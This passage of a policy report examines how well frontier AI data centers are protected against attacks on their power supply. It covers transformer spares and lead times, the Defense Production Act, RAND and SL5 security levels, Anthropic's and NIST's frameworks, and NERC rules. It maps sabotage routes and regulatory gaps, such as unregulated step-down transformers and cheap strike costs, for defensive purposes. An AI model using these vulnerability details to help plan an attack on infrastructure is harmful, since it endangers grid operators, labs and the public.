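| 2 | 1.4% | 19% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 7% | 24% |

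If a replacement takes three years to arrive, the company needs three spares to be slightly safer than it would be with one spare and a one-year wait. Culler and colleagues put the price of a custom unit at $2 million to $10 million, so the two extra spares cost $4 million to $20 million. That is small next to the $4 billion of computing that a six-month outage would waste at a one-gigawatt site. A $10 million spare would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of such an outage by a quarter of a percentage point over its life.

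Transformers don't fail independently when the damage is deliberate. An attacker can destroy several in one night, and the Metcalf attack damaged 17. Suppose that, on top of ordinary failures, there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that destroys ten of the company's transformers. Over a three-year wait, this raises the chance that three spares will be too few from about 7 percent to 9 percent. Doubling the stock to six spares almost eliminates the risk from ordinary failures, but a 3 percent chance of running out remains, nearly all of it from the possible attack.

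A design flaw that affects every unit from one factory would also cause failures in clusters. So would a war, which might at the same time bring attacks that cause more failures and export restrictions that lengthen the wait for replacements. Spares are a good defense against random failures, but a company that fears sabotage also needs to keep its transformers apart and have another way to supply its load.

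### Sharing spares and standardizing designs

Companies can save money by sharing spare transformers. If five companies like the one in the example each held three spares, there would be a 29 percent chance that at least one of them ran out during a three-year wait. A shared pool of 12, three fewer than they would own separately, would have only about a 4 percent chance of running out, because the companies are unlikely to all have an unusually high number of failures in the same few years.

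Some American utilities already have sharing agreements, and RMI suggests that the Department of Energy could help arrange more. An AI company may not be able to join a scheme for utilities, so it should ask whether its own utility belongs to one and whether the scheme covers transformers that serve a single large customer. The members also need to agree beforehand on who gets the last spare, because a hospital and several towns would have a strong claim to it over a training run.

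Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for a national Strategic Transformer Reserve modeled on the country's oil reserve. At Culler and colleagues' prices, 100 large transformers would cost between $200 million and $1 billion. Transformers are much harder to stockpile than oil, because a spare with the wrong voltage is useless, while one barrel of oil can usually replace another. Buying 100 now would also add to an order backlog that is already too long.

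A virtual reserve avoids the last problem. The Congressional Research Service describes one for distribution transformers, in which the government sets a quota and buys units only if other customers don't order enough to meet it. Manufacturers would then have a reason to build factories without fearing the next fall in demand. The government might spend little while demand stays high, but it would have few transformers in storage if an attack came soon.

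Pools and reserves both work better with standard designs. If utilities chose from a few dozen transformer models instead of thousands, factories could build some in advance and each spare would fit more sites, though some sites would get a transformer slightly larger or less efficient than a custom design. Standardizing the whole grid could take decades because utilities have little reason to replace equipment that still works. A company building several similar campuses at once can standardize immediately, and this is probably the cheapest step open to a frontier lab or its developer.

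### New factories

Manufacturers have begun to expand. Hitachi Energy is investing $1 billion, which includes a new factory in Virginia, according to RMI. Wood Mackenzie reports that Siemens Energy is converting a gas turbine plant to make transformers, which eases the transformer shortage but somewhat worsens the shortage of gas turbines. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity to open in 2026, with the United States adding the most. If that is annual output, it would be enough for nearly 2,000 transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes each.

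New transformer plants can take several years to reach full production. RMI expects shortages to last until at least 2030 and notes that most of the investment is in final assembly, which does little to increase the supply of steel and copper. American-made transformers cost an estimated 10 to 25 percent more than imported ones. On a $10 million unit, that is at most $2.5 million, which is easily worth paying if an idle gigawatt campus gets the unit even one day sooner.

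The United States has charged a 50 percent tariff on imported steel articles for transformers since August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The tariff protects the few American steelmakers but raises costs for the transformer factories that the government also wants to encourage.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president support industries that national defense depends on. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on 20 April, calls the country's capacity to make and install large grid equipment "dangerously limited". It covers items including transformers, breakers, protective relays and core steel, and authorizes the Department of Energy to buy equipment, promise future purchases and help pay for new production.

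A determination of this kind grants legal permission but does not provide funding. ENR's *Trump taps Defense Production Act to address grid equipment, energy project bottlenecks* reported that officials had not yet named any projects or funding, and RMI says implementation will depend partly on Congress. The department received $375 million in January 2026 to strengthen the supply of grid equipment. That would buy fewer than 40 large transformers at $10 million each, or cover a little over a third of an investment like Hitachi's, so it would do more good as loans or purchase guarantees than as direct purchases.

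The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points out that the Biden administration made similar determinations in June 2022, which also covered transformers. Average waits were still longer in 2024 than in 2021. The earlier determinations may have kept the shortage from being even worse, but they did not end it.

Another part of the act could help sooner. A March 2026 order gave the Department of Energy authority over how companies allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Harris and Harris expect that such powers could considerably shorten the wait for a critical component. In an emergency, the government could move a damaged campus to the front of the queue, but another customer would then wait longer because the number of transformers would not increase. The power would therefore be much less useful if many sites needed replacements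 at once than after a single attack.

### Buying from allies

The United States imported $77.1 billion of lithium-ion batteries, switchgear and transformers in 2025, up from $33.2 billion in 2020, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing. New American factories could not plausibly replace all of these imports within a few years. Buying from allies is faster, and American companies already largely do so for transformers and breakers. Rystad Energy reports that two large American cloud companies signed contracts with South Korea's Hyosung for very high-voltage transformers in September 2026.

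The August order could complicate this. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* notes that importers already face tariffs, domestic content rules and several other sets of restrictions. The Department of Energy has until 24 December 2026 to publish the detailed rules. Rystad Energy warns that a broad definition of foreign ownership could cover factories in South Korea or Mexico that use Chinese capital or components. The order lets the department publish a list of approved vendors and equipment, which could soften the effect.

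Until the rules appear, a developer can protect itself through its contracts. It can order spares with the original equipment, while the factory is set up to make them, and ask for drawings detailed enough for a second company to build a replacement. For batteries, it can buy several years' worth of spare modules and make sure local technicians can service the control system.

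## What lab security frameworks say about power

A lab that wants its cloud company to stock spare transformers, or to log remote connections to a UPS, needs a standard it can write into the contract. Several organizations have published security standards and policies for frontier AI since 2024. Most of these documents started from the problem of model theft, and they offer much less against an attacker who only wants to switch the model off.

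### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the five Security Levels that much of the later work uses. The levels rank systems by the attackers they could probably stop. The report also identifies 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

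| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

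The levels measure protection against the theft and misuse of weights. Burning an electrical transformer gives an attacker no weights, so a site could lose power for six months without dropping a level. Harris and Harris treat theft and disruption as distinct dangers, describing the American AI supply chain as exposed to both "espionage and denial operations" (attacks that stop a system from working).

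The special forces operator whom Harris and Harris quote thought that a crippling strike on a data center would cost less than $20,000. That is roughly twice the SL2 budget in the table and a fiftieth of the SL3 budget. Even if people and planning raised the cost tenfold, an SL3 attacker could afford five such strikes. A site might therefore rate SL5 for keeping secrets but closer to SL2 for staying in operation.

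RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research ideas. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes five levels of protection, which again address unauthorized disclosure. Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, has since moved toward a broader goal. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program against sabotage and malicious modification as well as theft, and includes the security of the facilities.

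### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out specific requirements for the highest level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security that can withstand the most capable states.

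The standard's stated aims are broader than RAND's. They include availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, and its threat model includes states that want to stop a rival from developing advanced AI. An attack on a lab's electricity would serve that purpose, so it falls within the standard's scope.

The first draft, version 0.1, has 43 controls, or specific security requirements. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine concern the supply chain, and only three concern physical protection. These three cover visitor escorts, double-doored entrances and stray electronic signals. None of the 43 is mainly about keeping the power on.

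Electricity comes up directly in three places. The servers are in Red Zones, hardened areas built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold classified information. Each Red Zone needs equipment that conditions its power supply, so nobody can learn what the computers are doing by analyzing the power line. Power cables must not leave gaps where they pass through the walls. One of the open questions listed in an appendix is how far to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that separate Red Zones share.

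The open question could be about leaks, outages or both. Two zones that share a UPS would lose power together if it failed, and someone with access to its readings might learn about the work in both. Separate equipment would solve both problems, but it would cost more and add to orders that already take years to fill.

The zones reflect a concern with secrecy. A system belongs in a Red Zone if it has network access to protected information. There, two authorized people must be present at all times, visiting technicians need a continuous escort, and guards must respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secrets. A transformer or generator has no access to the weights, so it can stand outside the Red Zone, where the draft suggests layers such as perimeter fencing but sets few firm requirements. This is a sensible way to prevent theft, but guards should also pay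 attention to the equipment that would take longest to replace after sabotage.

Thiergart and colleagues also let a lab choose which of the intelligence agencies' construction rules to follow, depending on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. A lab could therefore follow their draft closely without accounting for sabotage in its building plans.

Several supply chain controls would help with power if a lab applied them to electrical equipment. They call for varied suppliers to remove single points of failure where possible, designs that can use parts from more than one company, and inspection of critical hardware. They also call for passing security requirements down to subcontractors and examining "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". At Abilene, that would extend beyond Oracle and Crusoe to the makers of the turbines and UPS units.

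The draft's detailed examples are mostly AI chips and network equipment. Chips in the most protected areas must reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, but the draft sets no similar rule for a UPS or a generator controller. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The same idea would suit backup power, but with two UPS units in parallel, each large enough to keep the servers running if the other fails.

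Some of the gaps exist because Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as additions to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog already has controls for protecting power equipment and cables, and for a UPS that allows an orderly shutdown or a switch to longer-term backup. The complete SL5 standard will build on strict government baselines that draw on the same catalog. A site that meets the complete standard would therefore probably need backup power, even though the 43 additions don't require it.

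But the first version is meant to cover anything labs must plan years in advance. Large transformers fit that description as well as anything in the draft, since the average wait for one is 128 weeks. A lab that began ordering spares in 2028 would probably not have them by 2029.

### When secrecy makes outages worse

The strictest SL5 rules would rule out some of the best defenses against a long outage. Computers with direct access to the most sensitive weights must be in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single facility. No network may directly connect two enclaves, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The limit should make copying the weights impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt.

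The draft sets no number for the limit. For example, if the lab wanted the theft of a model with a trillion weights (eight trillion bits) to take a year, the limit would be about 250 kilobits a second, slower than an early home broadband line. A full checkpoint can be several times larger than the weights alone, so sending one to another site at that rate could take several years.

Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. A network of campuses training one model synchronously, as Microsoft envisages, could not work this way. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules might make training across several sites infeasible, and ask for ideas. They mention one speculative approach, in which sites exchange results once a day by courier.

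Backups are an easier problem. If a courier took a checkpoint to a distant site once a week, and the journey took a day, the newest copy there would be four and a half days old on average. If the main site burned down, a lab with a one-gigawatt site would lose about $99 million of computing, on top of the delay in finding somewhere to resume. Repeating months of training would cost much more.

A second enclave with its own copy of a finished model could take over a lab's internal inference if the first went offline. This would not directly help customers, because the SL5 Network, the isolated network that contains the enclaves, is closed to the public. The standard is mainly meant for a lab whose models do most of its research. A company with an SL5 research network could still run its public chatbot from data centers with ordinary security and a single grid connection.

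Measures that protect secrecy sometimes also protect reliability. The SL5 Network must not connect to outside networks, so a UPS controller on it could not have a remote link to the manufacturer. However, many data centers keep power controls on a separate building network, which the ban might not cover.

The software rules also give some protection against hostile workloads. Only approved and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, which would keep out a paying customer like the one in the Bit2Watt study. Elsewhere in the SL5 Network, AI models can write and run experiments without full human review, provided they stay in confined environments. Confinement restricts what a program can access, but an attack like Bit2Watt needs no special access. A limit on how quickly each experiment can change its power use would fill this gap.

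### Anthropic's policy and roadmap

Anthropic has published both a long-term policy and a list of dated security goals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A data center blackout would rarely qualify, and because it stops models from running, a policy about the harm they might cause has little reason to discuss it.

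The security measures in Anthropic's policy focus on the theft or alteration of model weights. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not promise to do so alone. Most of the policy's many references to sabotage concern sabotage by AI systems. Its table of risks lists energy as a field of research that AI might speed up, but has no entry for the electricity supply.

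Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) goes a little further. Its security aim is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". On 19 October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centers, explaining that such security matters more as it builds its own. Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a longer list of goals, which includes these, by 1 July 2027. It does not specify in its summary whether the new goals extend to substations, generators or cooling.

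Physical security has had to compete with other work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a February plan to test, at a very small scale, how research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need, but "did not focus on" physical controls.

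Anthropic's earlier plans for physical security focused on espionage. A list from October 2024, which Anthropic keeps with the policy's history, includes searching its premises for listening devices and intruders and staging mock break-ins. These measures suit an office better than a power plant. The October 2026 goals are therefore a change in emphasis, even if they turn out to cover only the data center site.

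Anthropic's documents are not evidence of what its competitors do. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, and the companies depend on different landlords, utilities and equipment.

### What state laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. A lab could comply without mentioning electricity. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which mainly cover harm from stolen or altered weights, loss of control over a model, and the catastrophic risks the law defines. A long blackout that left the weights untouched would probably not count, even if an attacker had caused it.

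New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both deadlines would be too long for attacks on power, since a warning is most useful to other data centers within minutes.

These laws aim to protect the public from dangerous AI, and adding rules on power failures could distract from that. The case for such rules will grow as hospitals and governments come to rely on a few models, but a law on the reliability of essential services may be a better place for them.

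### NIST's draft stops at the servers

NIST is writing security guidance for AI data centers, and private companies may use it voluntarily. The first public draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), came out in July, and NIST accepted comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that run AI work, store data, manage the machines and give users access.

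It leaves out the operational technology (OT) that manages power and cooling, as well as the buildings, the site perimeter, the staff and the supply chain. A "correlative initiative" will cover them.

The draft recognizes that attacks on power and cooling controls can interrupt service, and it warns of "malicious power/thermal attacks" in data centers with several customers. It devotes more space to server management controllers. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face. They suggest defenses that include hardware that checks software before it runs.

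They also recommend ways to keep a training run going when something breaks, such as having the surviving machines repeat only the failed machine's part of a training step instead of restarting the whole run from a checkpoint. This works well for a faulty server, but a blackout may leave no surviving machines, and the lab would then need checkpoints and backup power.

The companion effort is at an early stage. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a two-day online workshop in July as part of the agency's standards work. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included a 75-minute session on facilities, covering operational technology, power, construction, and physical and personnel security. Two people from the US military's high-performance computing program led the session, and a separate group discussed the supply chain. NIST does not appear to have published a draft on facilities since then.

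Dividing the work this way is reasonable, because electrical engineers and software engineers know different things. But some defenses, such as saving a final checkpoint on battery power, depend on both. The UPS belongs in the future document and the training software in the existing draft, so NIST will have to make sure one of the documents covers how they work together.

General security standards don't fill the gap either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used ones, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a frontier training site. It finds that these standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not written for AI training, and it recommends adapting them rather than writing new ones. It also says that physical and OT weaknesses matter more when the attacker is a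 state.

The foundation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so it wants strong access controls on checkpoint storage. It also wants the industry to agree on names and response plans for AI-specific incidents, but its examples are theft, poisoning and manipulation, and don't include a long power failure. The analysis assumes a data center with one owner and one tenant, so it doesn't cover how Oracle, Crusoe and Lancium divide responsibility at Abilene, or how to get all three to follow the same standard.

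It also notes that security teams find it harder to contain an attack when every hour of lost computing is expensive, which applies strongly to power. An idle one-gigawatt site wastes about $900,000 an hour. An engineer who only suspects an intruder in the generator controls will hesitate to disconnect anything at that price, so managers should decide beforehand who can order a shutdown and on what evidence.

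### How the frameworks compare

In the table below, "covered" would mean that a framework sets a specific requirement for power equipment. "Partly" means it names the threat or sets a more general requirement that would help. The Anthropic column reflects Anthropic's policy and the main goals in its public roadmap.

| Route of attack | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Anthropic | NIST SP 800-239 draft |
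|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage to power equipment | Partly: layers of site security, but strict rules only for Red Zones | Partly: goals for data center physical security | Absent: left to the companion effort |
| Intrusion into power control systems | Absent | Absent | Partly: names the threat |
| Compromised firmware | Partly: inspection and supplier checks | Absent for power equipment | Partly: server management controllers |
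| Hostile workloads | Partly: code approval in Weight Enclaves | Absent | Partly: names power and heat attacks |
| Withheld spare parts | Partly: several suppliers where feasible | Absent | Absent |

No framework in the table fully covers any of the five routes. The SL5 draft has the best coverage because its supply chain controls are broad enough to include electrical equipment, though a lab could also read them as applying only to computers. Intrusion into control systems is the most surprising gap, given how much of each document deals with hackers. The documents mostly focus on systems an attacker could use to reach the model weights, which don't include a breaker's controller.

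Several of the "Partly" marks in the table are generous, because naming a threat does not by itself protect against it. A company that followed every recommendation in the NIST draft might still have a generator that doesn't start.

### How much of this is the labs' job?

Labs can influence the security of their power supply because they choose their sites and negotiate their leases. They can refuse a site with one vulnerable connection, or pay for a second. The SL5 draft already expects them to impose requirements on suppliers several contracts away. Labs can reasonably object that they don't own the equipment, and a promise by OpenAI to guard a substation would mean little if a utility owned it and employed the guards. That objection weakens as labs build their own facilities, which Anthropic is now doing.

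A lab might also argue that it would keep the power on without a framework requiring it. An outage immediately costs the facility's owner money, while the harm from a stolen model may fall mostly on other people. This is probably the labs' best argument, and it explains why public frameworks concentrate on theft. But commercial incentives give owners little reason to consider losses to customers and the grid. They also favor designs that suit ordinary faults better than attacks. Microsoft, for example, left the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta without a UPS.

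Published documents may also omit measures that exist in private. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap, partly to keep information about its protections from attackers. A map of a lab's backup supplies would also help attackers, so silence about power is only weak evidence of neglect. It isn't evidence of protection either, so customers deciding whether to depend on a lab can't tell from these documents whether its power supply is protected.

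Labs could resolve much of this by publishing results instead of methods. A lab could state that its public service would survive the loss of any one site, or that it always keeps a checkpoint less than a week old at another site. Neither statement would reveal where to strike. An independent reviewer could check the details in confidence. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers to see its risk reports with few or no redactions, and the company could ask them to review power too.

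For availability, it would make more sense to grade labs by recovery time than by RAND's measure. A standard against theft has to concentrate on prevention because nobody can take back stolen weights, but a lab can recover from an outage. No private company could stop a state with $1 billion and an army from damaging a substation. A high grade might require a lab to restore public service within an hour of losing its largest site, and to resume training within a week.

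Such a standard would also be easier to test than one for protecting weights, because a lab can disconnect a site from the grid during a quiet period and time the recovery. It can't reproduce an attack by a thousand state hackers to find out whether its weights are safe.

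## What critical-infrastructure rules require

No law requires a lab to follow the SL5 Standard or NIST's draft guidance. A large utility that supplies the lab's campus, however, must follow security standards or risk a fine. Those standards are designed to keep the grid stable, and the grid can stay stable even after losing a substation that the campus depends on.

### What utilities have to do

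The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the American bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. NERC (2026) describes its authority as extending to each "user, owner or operator" of that system, which could include a large data center. But its standards bind only companies it has registered for a particular role, such as owning transmission lines or operating a power plant, and no such role is in force yet for data centers. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards.

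NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require a utility to first sort its control computers into high, medium and low impact, according to how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. For high- and medium-impact computers, the utility must check the backgrounds of people with access, restrict network connections, review new security updates every 35 days and keep a recovery plan. If an attack succeeds, it must notify CISA and the industry's information-sharing center within an hour, but it doesn't have to notify its customers.

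Low-impact systems have a much shorter list of requirements. In March, FERC (2026) approved a stronger version of these requirements, CIP-003-11, which makes utilities verify the identity of remote users and watch for malicious traffic at low-impact sites with outside connections. NERC was worried about a simultaneous attack on many small sites, like the one that later hit Poland's wind and solar farms.

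CIP-013, a supply-chain standard in force since 2020, requires a utility to follow a written plan for managing vendor risk when it buys high- or medium-impact systems. The plan must cover how vendors will report security incidents and known flaws, how the utility will check that software is genuine, and how it will control vendors' remote access. A related standard requires the utility to be able to see and cut off a vendor's remote session.

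These are sensible answers to the firmware problems that worry data center operators, but CIP-013 regulates how a utility buys equipment, not the equipment itself. It doesn't ban any supplier or require the utility to reopen old contracts, and it can't make a vendor accept the terms. A 2025 FERC rule directs NERC to strengthen the supply chain standards and extend them to more equipment.

CIP-014 covers physical attacks. FERC approved it in 2014, the year after gunmen damaged the Metcalf substation. Transmission owners must study their most connected substations and identify any whose loss could make the grid unstable, split it apart or set off cascading failures. They must then assess the threats to each one, write a security plan, and have an outside party review both. NERC (2026) put a revised version, CIP-014-4, on the agenda for its board's mid-year meeting, along with a broader standard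 for detecting intruders inside control networks.

### One substation, several sets of rules

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus takes its power from a 345-kilovolt substation that a utility owns. The campus's developer owns the transformers just inside the campus fence, which lower the voltage to 34.5 kilovolts.

The substation's rating depends mainly on its connections. NERC assigns it 1,300 points for each 345-kilovolt line to another substation. The substation has medium impact if it connects to at least three others and scores more than 3,000. It would reach 3,900 points and medium impact with lines to three other substations, but with only two lines it would score 2,600 and usually have low impact. The campus's demand doesn't affect the score or the rating.

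Under another NERC criterion, an automatic emergency system that can cut off 300 MW or more of demand is rated medium impact. That criterion doesn't cover controls that dispatchers operate by hand, though these are usually in a control center that is rated high or medium impact anyway.

The same points determine whether the utility has to study the substation under CIP-014. It has to if the substation has three lines, but usually doesn't if there are only two. After the study, the utility has to write a security plan only if losing the substation could destabilize the wider grid. PJM's grid stayed stable when it lost 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026, so losing 1,000 MW is unlikely to destabilize it. An attack could therefore leave the campus without power for months even if the utility had complied with the standard.

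The rules do not cover the developer's transformers. NERC generally counts a transformer as part of the regulated grid only if it operates at 100 kilovolts or more on both sides, and these operate at 34.5 kilovolts on one side. The definition does not depend on how long a replacement takes to arrive, which averages 128 weeks. A line that only carries power from one substation to a customer is also exempt. A campus connected to two substations may lose that exemption, because power could flow through its yard from one substation to the other.

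| Equipment | NERC security standards that apply |
|---|---|
| Utility control center | Usually the high- or medium-impact requirements |
| Utility substation with two 345-kilovolt lines | Usually the low-impact requirements only |
| Utility substation with three such lines | Medium-impact requirements and a CIP-014 study |
| Developer's step-down transformers | None |
| Campus switchgear, UPS and backup generators | None |
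| Behind-the-meter plant that exports little power | Usually none |
| Off-grid plant | None |

Large on-site power plants can be exempt from NERC's critical-infrastructure rules. NERC excludes generation on the customer's side of the meter if it sends no more than 75 megavolt-amperes (about 75 MW) to the grid and the customer has an arrangement for standby power. A one-gigawatt plant could qualify for this exclusion if the campus used nearly all its output. If the same plant sold its power to the public, its owner would have to register with NERC and secure its control system.

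Under NERC's planning standards, a utility that has no spare for equipment with a lead time of a year or more must study how the grid would perform without that equipment, but it doesn't have to buy a spare. Its planners can also accept that a customer on a single line will lose power when that line fails, because the standards treat the outage as a direct consequence of the fault, not as a failure of the grid.

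Utilities often do more than the minimum, and state regulators can require them to. But a utility's compliance with NERC CIP does not guarantee that an AI company's substation has guards or a security plan. The company should ask the utility what the substation's impact rating is and whether CIP-014 applies, though the utility may insist on a confidentiality agreement before it answers.

### NERC's new rules for large computing sites

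NERC focused on data centers because they had repeatedly disconnected from the grid, removing hundreds of megawatts of load at a time. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, with seven "essential actions".

| Action in the alert | Possible effect on security |
|---|---|
| Collect data on each site, including its UPS settings and whether it trains or runs models | Gives utilities more confidential data to protect |
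| Study how the grid would respond if computing sites disconnected | Also prepares operators for a deliberate disconnection |
| Review a site again if its size, settings or purpose changes | May bring unexpected changes to light |
| Test each site before it enters service | Finds bad settings, but probably not an intruder |
| Reduce the loss of load after ordinary faults | Limits what a saboteur can achieve by damaging one line |
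| Install fault recorders | Helps investigators find the cause of an event |
| Set up communication with each site and send it instructions | Allows faster warnings, but adds a channel to secure |

The right-hand column is an inference, because NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) presents the actions as ways to keep the grid reliable and includes no security measure. NERC sent the alert to transmission owners, grid operators and planners, not to data centers. Recipients had until 3 August to report their progress. NERC said in a July update that companies "must implement" the actions, but according to the alert itself, they face no penalty for failing to. In August, NERC was still reviewing the responses for a report to FERC that autumn (Henry and Quigley, 2026, *Texas RE Update*).

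Binding rules for computational loads are being developed. In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for these loads by 31 December 2026, along with rules for registering the companies responsible. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC supported the work NERC had already begun but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

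NERC's April draft would have required registration for sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts or more. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the August draft raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts and created separate roles for a site's owner and its operator. At Abilene, Crusoe would probably have to register as the owner. OpenAI would probably have no duties, because it neither owns nor runs the buildings. An off-grid campus of any size would be exempt, because the definition covers only sites supplied by the bulk power system.

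*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the drafts for the Texas grid operator's working group. CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data planners need to model a site. CLO-002 requires sites to share operating data and obey instructions from grid operators, and it includes training in spoken, person-to-person instructions. CLO-003 requires fault recorders and a process for coordinating protection settings. The list of drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment includes no security standard.

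NERC shortened the comment period on its draft reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads from a planned 45 days to 30, and its chief executive urged industry leaders to help pass them on the first ballot. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

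NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) scheduled the board's decision for December, but NERC seems to have acted earlier. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November. Data centers will have no duties under the rules until FERC approves the rules and NERC registers the data centers, so 2027 is the earliest realistic date.

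PJM's separate proposal could take effect sooner. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes PJM's filing of 16 November, which would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through brief voltage or frequency disturbances, known as ride-through. New sites would have to comply from 16 January 2027 and existing ones within a year. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030. NERC has left ride-through for later standards, so PJM's rule would probably do more than NERC's first standards to limit the effect of sabotage, although PJM wrote it to deal with accidents.

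All of this concerns reliability, but FERC could also address cybersecurity, which reliability standards can cover, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). Registration would not automatically bring data centers under NERC CIP, because each standard lists the roles it applies to and the existing standards don't include the new roles. Meier reports that NERC's large-load group had a security white paper and a request for a security standard on its agenda, and in August was referring both to NERC's Security Working Group.

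Starting with reliability is reasonable, because data centers have repeatedly disconnected from the grid by accident and nobody has publicly documented an attack causing this. Registration is also the hard part. Once NERC knows who owns and operates each large site, it can add security duties through another standard instead of building a new system.

### Would designation help?

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology. Each sector has a lead federal agency that assesses risks, shares information about threats and coordinates emergency response.

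Designating a sector as critical infrastructure doesn't by itself create mandatory security standards. Electricity has them because Congress gave FERC the power to enforce them. Several other designated sectors rely mostly on voluntary guidance.

Data centers don't have their own sector because the list of critical-infrastructure sectors groups infrastructure by what it does for the country. A data center that hosts cloud software belongs at least partly to the information technology sector, for which CISA is the lead agency. One that serves a bank or a hospital also matters to the agencies responsible for finance or health. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody in charge when someone attacks a data center. It adds that inspections focus on the site, while separate regulators oversee the upstream control systems that supply it.

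The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become a 17th critical-infrastructure sector under CISA, with federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security. It also proposes more money and staff for CISA, and a body to coordinate the protection of water, power and data infrastructure. It estimates that the country needs at least $2 billion more for defenses by 2030, and $500 billion more for AI computing. The much larger figure for computing reflects its view that spare capacity is itself a defense.

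Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate the whole AI industry as critical infrastructure, from chip factories to the services that deliver models to customers. It also wants Congress to authorize security baselines. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* applies CISA's four-part test: the candidate should be a coherent sector, its disruption should be debilitating, existing rules should leave a gap, and coordination should bring a real benefit.

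ARI also counts transmission and on-site generation as part of the AI sector when they exist to run AI facilities. Under that definition, a substation dedicated to a campus could belong to both the AI and energy sectors and have two lead agencies. This would at least draw attention to equipment that NERC's scoring leaves out, but the agencies would have to agree on how to divide the work. The American Security Project's coordinating body might settle such cases.

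The argument is weakest on whether a disruption would be debilitating. The London outage in October affected hospitals and courts because they used the data center that failed. A month without power at a training campus would be a disaster for the lab, but most of the public would not notice. The test therefore fits sites that serve essential users better than frontier training, unless the government considers the pace of AI development vital to national security.

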